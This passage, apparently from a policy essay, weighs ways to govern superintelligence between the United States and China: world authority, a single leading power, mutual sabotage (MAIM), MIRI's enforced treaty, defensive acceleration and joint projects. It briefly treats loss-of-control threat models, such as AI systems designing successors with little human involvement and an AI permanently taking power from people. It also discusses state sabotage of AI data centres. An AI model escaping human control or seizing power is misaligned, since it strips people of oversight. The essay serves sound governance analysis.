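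The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But the EU's members already had a common court and generally obeyed it, and the fines apply to companies, not to governments that build AI for their own use.

Asia Times reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Amodei's plan begins with coordination among democracies. Two such groups with separate rules might each be easier to run than one large group, but Braumoeller found more conflict between international orders than within them.

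### From talk to penalties

Agreements between rivals differ in how much they require. The least demanding commit the parties only to talk. More demanding ones add, in order, a duty to notify, shared standards, verified limits, and penalties for breaking those limits.

| Level | American AI companies | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Public calls for a slowdown | Three meetings of leaders in 2026, and an AI dialogue |
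| Notification | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access for outside evaluators, who would report incidents | Incident channel agreed, with no published rules for using it |
| Shared standards | Proposed | Exchange of testing practices expected, military understanding not confirmed by China |
| Verified limits | None on the pace of development, though the government can review models before release | None |
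| Penalties | The government can force a company to withdraw a model | None agreed, though each side can restrict the other's supplies |

The companies' column reaches the bottom of the table only because a government has authority over them. The firmest result between the governments so far is a promise to notify. Even the declaration on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin made in Shenzhen would not force any country to comply, as Putin said, according to The Korea Times.

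A promise to notify can still lead to limits and inspections. The Cold War hotline of 1963 was also only a means of communication, but the first American–Soviet limits on missiles followed nine years later, and the first treaty that let inspectors into missile sites came 15 years after that. At the same pace from September 2026, the United States and China would agree on limits to AI in about 2035 and on inspectors in about 2050. They could move faster because they can copy methods that the superpowers had to invent. They would probably need to move faster, since Amodei's warning concerns the next 12 months.

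## Would governing AI by force be more reliable, and at what cost?

If limits on AI came as slowly as those of the Cold War, they would arrive years after the dangers Amodei expects. Force could be quicker, because whoever uses it doesn't need everyone's consent. Some proposals would place all countries under a world authority or a single dominant power. Others would use force only against a state that builds superintelligence or defies a treaty, and a few are meant to work without force.

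### A world authority

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known case for much stronger authority. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one, no government could have kept the secret for long, and the few people who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

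Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of half the world's output for more than a decade. The condition has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And the motives of people and governments vary so widely that a few will cause destruction even if it badly harms them too. The term therefore covers each state's limited control over its own people as well as anarchy between states.

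Bostrom's remedy for destructive individuals is preventive policing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Persuading people to be less destructive would help much less. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because those who remained could still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

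Policing doesn't solve a race between states, and Bostrom notes that governments with more control over their populations have fought bloodier wars. He gives superintelligence as an example of such a race, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. His remedy is global governance strong enough to compel states, which on his argument could be an international institution or a single superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency.

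Bostrom relies on a pessimistic reading of the Long Peace. Both superpowers knew they might destroy each other, and they could have saved trillions of dollars by disarming, yet decades of talks achieved only limited cuts. He cites an estimate that nuclear war was more likely than not, though he acknowledges that Waltz and Mueller thought the risk was always low. If the peace was mostly luck, it would be reckless to rely on the same kind of restraint for a more dangerous technology.

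The main objection, which Bostrom raises himself, is that a world government might become a permanent tyranny. Other countries ended Nazi rule, but a world government would have no outsiders to defeat it. States with the most complete control over force have also found it easiest to kill their own people. Bostrom replies that a surveillance system built in calm times could include safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any search. It might also prevent a worse system that a frightened government would build in a crisis. He thinks the system might be worth having even if it made tyranny somewhat more likely. He doesn't claim to have settled this, or to have shown that there is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

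If permanent tyranny is as bad as devastation, a world authority is worth having only if it reduces the chance of devastation by more than it increases the chance of tyranny. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. It is also unclear how to create such an authority. Morris found that war, or the fear of it, created almost all large societies, but a war to unite today's great powers could cause the devastation the authority was supposed to prevent. Creating the authority by agreement would take the kind of cooperation that Bostrom doubts states can manage.

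### One country in front

A country that reached superintelligence first might not need anyone's agreement. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a moderate version of this strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. The coalition's lead could be temporary. Amodei wrote this before he called for a slowdown.

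A country far ahead in AI has time to be careful, which makes a large lead attractive for safety. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The surest way to lengthen that lead may be to let AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider this the stage at which people are most likely to lose control. A country might therefore have to run the greatest risk of losing control to gain time to be careful.

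A rival might also attack before the leader succeeds. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. A promise not to abuse the lead would be hard to believe, for the reasons Fearon gave. Delaney considers a technical version of such a promise, in which American AI systems would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any successor that lacked this rule. He doubts that the United States would accept so strong a constraint.

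But a lead in AI might not be enough to dominate a nuclear power. China could keep its nuclear command systems off any network, and Delaney thinks that even an attack with swarms of tiny drones would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. A country strong enough to win any war could therefore still lose cities in winning it. If a lead in AI wouldn't prevent that, China has less reason to attack early, and the United States has less to gain by racing.

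The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin or building a bomb. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* points out that the only country to use nuclear weapons did so when no other country had them, and argues that parity is probably necessary for governing AI too. But this is one case, the United States was already at war with Japan, and it never used the bomb against the Soviet Union during its monopoly. Still, the superpowers agreed to limit their missiles only after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

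Governing AI by force relies on the theory that a dominant country keeps the peace. The evidence for that theory comes mostly from relations among American allies, who had accepted American protection. It is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to losing its independence.

### Mutual sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang assume the opposite, that no great power will let a rival get that far. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that states will sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would begin with covert interference in training and could move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. Fear of such attacks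 would stop states from trying. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists as an advantage of such deterrence that it slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up.

Under mutual assured destruction, which MAIM's name recalls, a nuclear power retaliates after an attack. MAIM instead requires a state to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, which stayed stable because neither side could disarm the other. Under MAIM, each side has to remain able to disable the other's AI, so protecting a data centre too well becomes a provocation. Delaney infers that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of computer security. Weaker security would also make AI models easier for criminals to steal.

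MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, tests the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. The table lists the criticisms alongside Hendrycks and Khoja's answers.

| Condition | Criticism | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A rival can't reach its goal without crossing a red line | Each step is small, and models can improve after training | AI research without human researchers is a usable line |
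| Others can see it cross the line | Even developers can't predict what a new model will do | Threats give states leverage to demand inspections |
| Both sides know where the line is | Automation increases by degrees | Vague lines also deter, as with cyberattacks on power grids |
| The threat is technically possible | Sabotage delays projects but doesn't end them | Data centres, laboratories and chip supplies are all vulnerable |
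| The threatening state would act | Open attacks could start a war | Attitudes will change as governments see the danger |
| The cost exceeds the gain | The prize may be world dominance | Sabotage need not stop every project to be useful |
| The rival weighs costs and gains | Fear or ambition may make leaders reckless | States would rather watch each other than race blindly |

The answer that threats can secure inspections is partly circular, as Abecassis points out. Without inspections, a state can't see whether its rival has crossed a line, so it doesn't clearly know when to carry out its threat and can't easily use that threat to obtain them. It could make a threat unrelated to AI instead, but that would mean blackmailing a nuclear power.

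Sabotage may also be too weak. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about an AI race, players often sabotaged each other's projects, but Abecassis had never seen this halt AI development. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) adds that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well attempt the project.

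A simple calculation shows when that objection holds. Suppose superintelligence is worth V to a state, a project costs C, and sabotage stops it with probability q. If the state risks only the cost of the project, it will try whenever

(1 − q) × V > C.

Suppose a state can spend 50 points on an AI project that would gain it 1,000 points. The threat of sabotage alone deters the state only if sabotage works more than 95 percent of the time. If it works only half the time, the state must also expect to lose another 900 points whenever its rival stops the project. The rival would have to attack much more than data centres to inflict a loss that large.

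Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Abecassis thinks it might happen too quickly for that. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since they are only months apart.

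Delaney's later review estimates how likely MAIM is to work, treating the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose its power, a 60 percent chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. Their product is about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by his definitions, the delay has already happened by the second step, so its chance is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17 percent is the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These numbers are guesses, but they imply that MAIM could lead to a serious confrontation about two-thirds as often as a settlement.

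The nuclear record suggests that 60 percent may be too high an estimate of China's willingness to attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither country did. The states that have suffered air strikes on their nuclear programmes, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is less risky than bombing, so China might still try it. But sabotage, like bombing, can drive dangerous work out of sight. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger weapons programme in secret. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

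The best defence of MAIM is that the threat of attack exists whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race gives states a reason to attack, so governments should discuss their limits and agree on gradual responses rather than improvise in a crisis. They also doubt that rivals will accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them. On this view, deterrence leads to inspections and then to an enforced agreement. Braumoeller suspected that fear had a similar effect after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the superpowers had come close to nuclear war first.

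### A treaty with force behind it

MIRI's draft treaty would begin with an agreement and use force to uphold it. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit. The halt could last for decades, until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe to build.

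The United States and China would form the first Executive Council. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If those failed, or in an emergency, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member would have to keep its attack proportionate and publicly state what would end it, and could not annex territory or overthrow a government.

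These rules would apply to countries that never signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. The draft therefore combines an enforced agreement among members with coercive control over everyone else.

The draft would treat the United States and China differently from other members. The council acts by consensus, including when it approves a short-notice inspection or finds that a country has broken the rules. The United States and China could each block a decision against itself, and at first no other country could. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto. The draft keeps it, but lets each superpower verify the other's compliance independently and take Protective Actions without the council's approval. Enforcement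 between the two would look much like MAIM, but with clearer red lines. Abecassis, who also worked on the draft, recommends in the MIRI essay that states draw their lines at chip production and large data centres, long before anyone automates AI research.

Members would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. That promise would be hard to rely on if foreign missiles had just hit a data centre in California or Inner Mongolia. The threat is much more believable against a small country, and non-proliferation has also worked by pressuring small countries. But such pressure failed to stop North Korea, and enforcement under the draft would have to succeed every time. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft would not let the great powers keep what it denies to others, which makes it fairer but also harder for them to accept.

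Critics could also object that a ban on research and tight control of computing would help authoritarian governments. The draft replies that the present course is worse, since superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Enforcing the ban would also require monitoring far fewer people than Bostrom's panopticon would, because only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance this research.

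That difference depends on the research ban working. If better algorithms kept reducing the number of chips a model needs, inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which MIRI's researchers consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. A treaty that didn't stop this research might therefore either fail or lead to the kind of surveillance its supporters want to avoid.

### Doing without an enforcer

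Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to make attacks harder instead of giving someone the power to punish them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that mainly protect, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and better ways to check information. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it stay decentralised. In his account, people can be safe without a Leviathan to punish attackers, as long as attacks usually fail.

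The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to avoid central control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly, which gives societies time to adapt. They think that keeping powerful models in a few hands would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure, so governments should prepare to withstand and recover from accidents and misuse. METR's finding that AI abilities are growing very quickly makes this argument riskier to rely on, but doesn't refute it, because the argument is about how long those abilities take to change the world.

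Mazarr applies similar reasoning to the great powers. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither the United States nor China would have a single moment to seize control or a last chance to stop the other from doing so. He proposes that they promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps pace with the other in AI and protects its essential systems. He also recommends hiding and dispersing data centres so that no first strike could succeed. This would make MAIM harder, but it would also make a limit on AI harder to verify, because inspectors need to know where the chips are.

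The strongest argument against all these proposals is that one defector may be enough to cause disaster. Suppose many groups could build a catastrophic weapon with AI, and one of them tries each year. Defences that stop 95 percent of attempts would still let one through every 20 years on average. MIRI's draft adds that attack may remain cheaper than defence in some fields, such as biological weapons. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have a dangerous head start if, for example, AI finds flaws in power-station software before anyone has fixed them. Resilience is a good answer to disasters that people can recover from, but they could not recover if an AI system permanently took power from them.

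Buterin accepts part of this objection. In 2025 he suggested an emergency brake in case weaker measures failed. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week, so that the world could cut its computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The permission would cover every chip or none, which would make it hard to use the brake against one country. The brake would still require a central authority, though a narrow one, and it would work only if governments had agreed to install it beforehand.

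Rivals could also build the most advanced AI together. A shared project would ease the commitment problem, because nobody would have to trust a winner to share the benefits. Great powers already cooperate this way on fusion research. The United States, China, Russia and others are building the ITER reactor in France, and they have continued despite sanctions and the war in Ukraine, though the reactor is more than ten years late. But fusion offers no quick military advantage, and a partner that leaves can't take the reactor home, whereas a partner in an AI project might copy the model. A shared project would also end the race only if nobody ran a separate project, and preventing that raises the same enforcement problem as the Baruch Plan. MIRI's draft mentions a jointly monitored project as one condition for ending the halt, not as a substitute for it.

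### Refusal, mistakes and reversal

The proposals differ most in what they would do to a country that says no, and in how bad an error would be.

| Approach | Who must consent | What happens to a refuser | What a mistake could cost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World authority | The great powers, unless one of them imposes it | It has to obey | Tyranny with no outsiders to end it | Perhaps never |
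| One country in front | Only that country and its allies | It falls under the leader's power | War, or loss of control of AI | Not if the lead lasts |
| Mutual sabotage | Nobody | Rivals attack its projects | War over a harmless project | Damage to computers can, a war can't |
| Treaty backed by force | The United States and China first | Sanctions, then possibly attack | War, or decades without the benefits of better AI | Yes, if the council agrees |
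| Defence and resilience | Nobody | Nothing, unless it causes harm | A disaster that defences fail to stop | Yes, unless the disaster is permanent |
| Joint project | Every leading AI power | It carries on alone unless others stop it | A partner steals the model | The partnership can, the theft can't |

States that use force still need to know what their rivals are doing, and their mistakes do more harm. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of running a forbidden project in a given year, and spies detect 90 percent of real projects but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. Only about 27 percent of their alarms would be real. A false alarm could lead to an attack on an innocent country under MAIM, but only to an awkward visit under an agreement with inspections. If an independent inspection as accurate as the spies also found a violation, the chance that the project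 was real would rise to 87 percent. States that plan to use force therefore need inspections at least as much as states that plan to rely on agreement.

Force is also least reliable where governing AI would most require it. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably stop a small country from building superintelligence, because that country would depend on others for chips and couldn't retaliate against both powers. But neither power could compel the other without risking nuclear war. Coercion therefore can't replace an agreement between the two, though such an agreement could make coercion effective against other countries.
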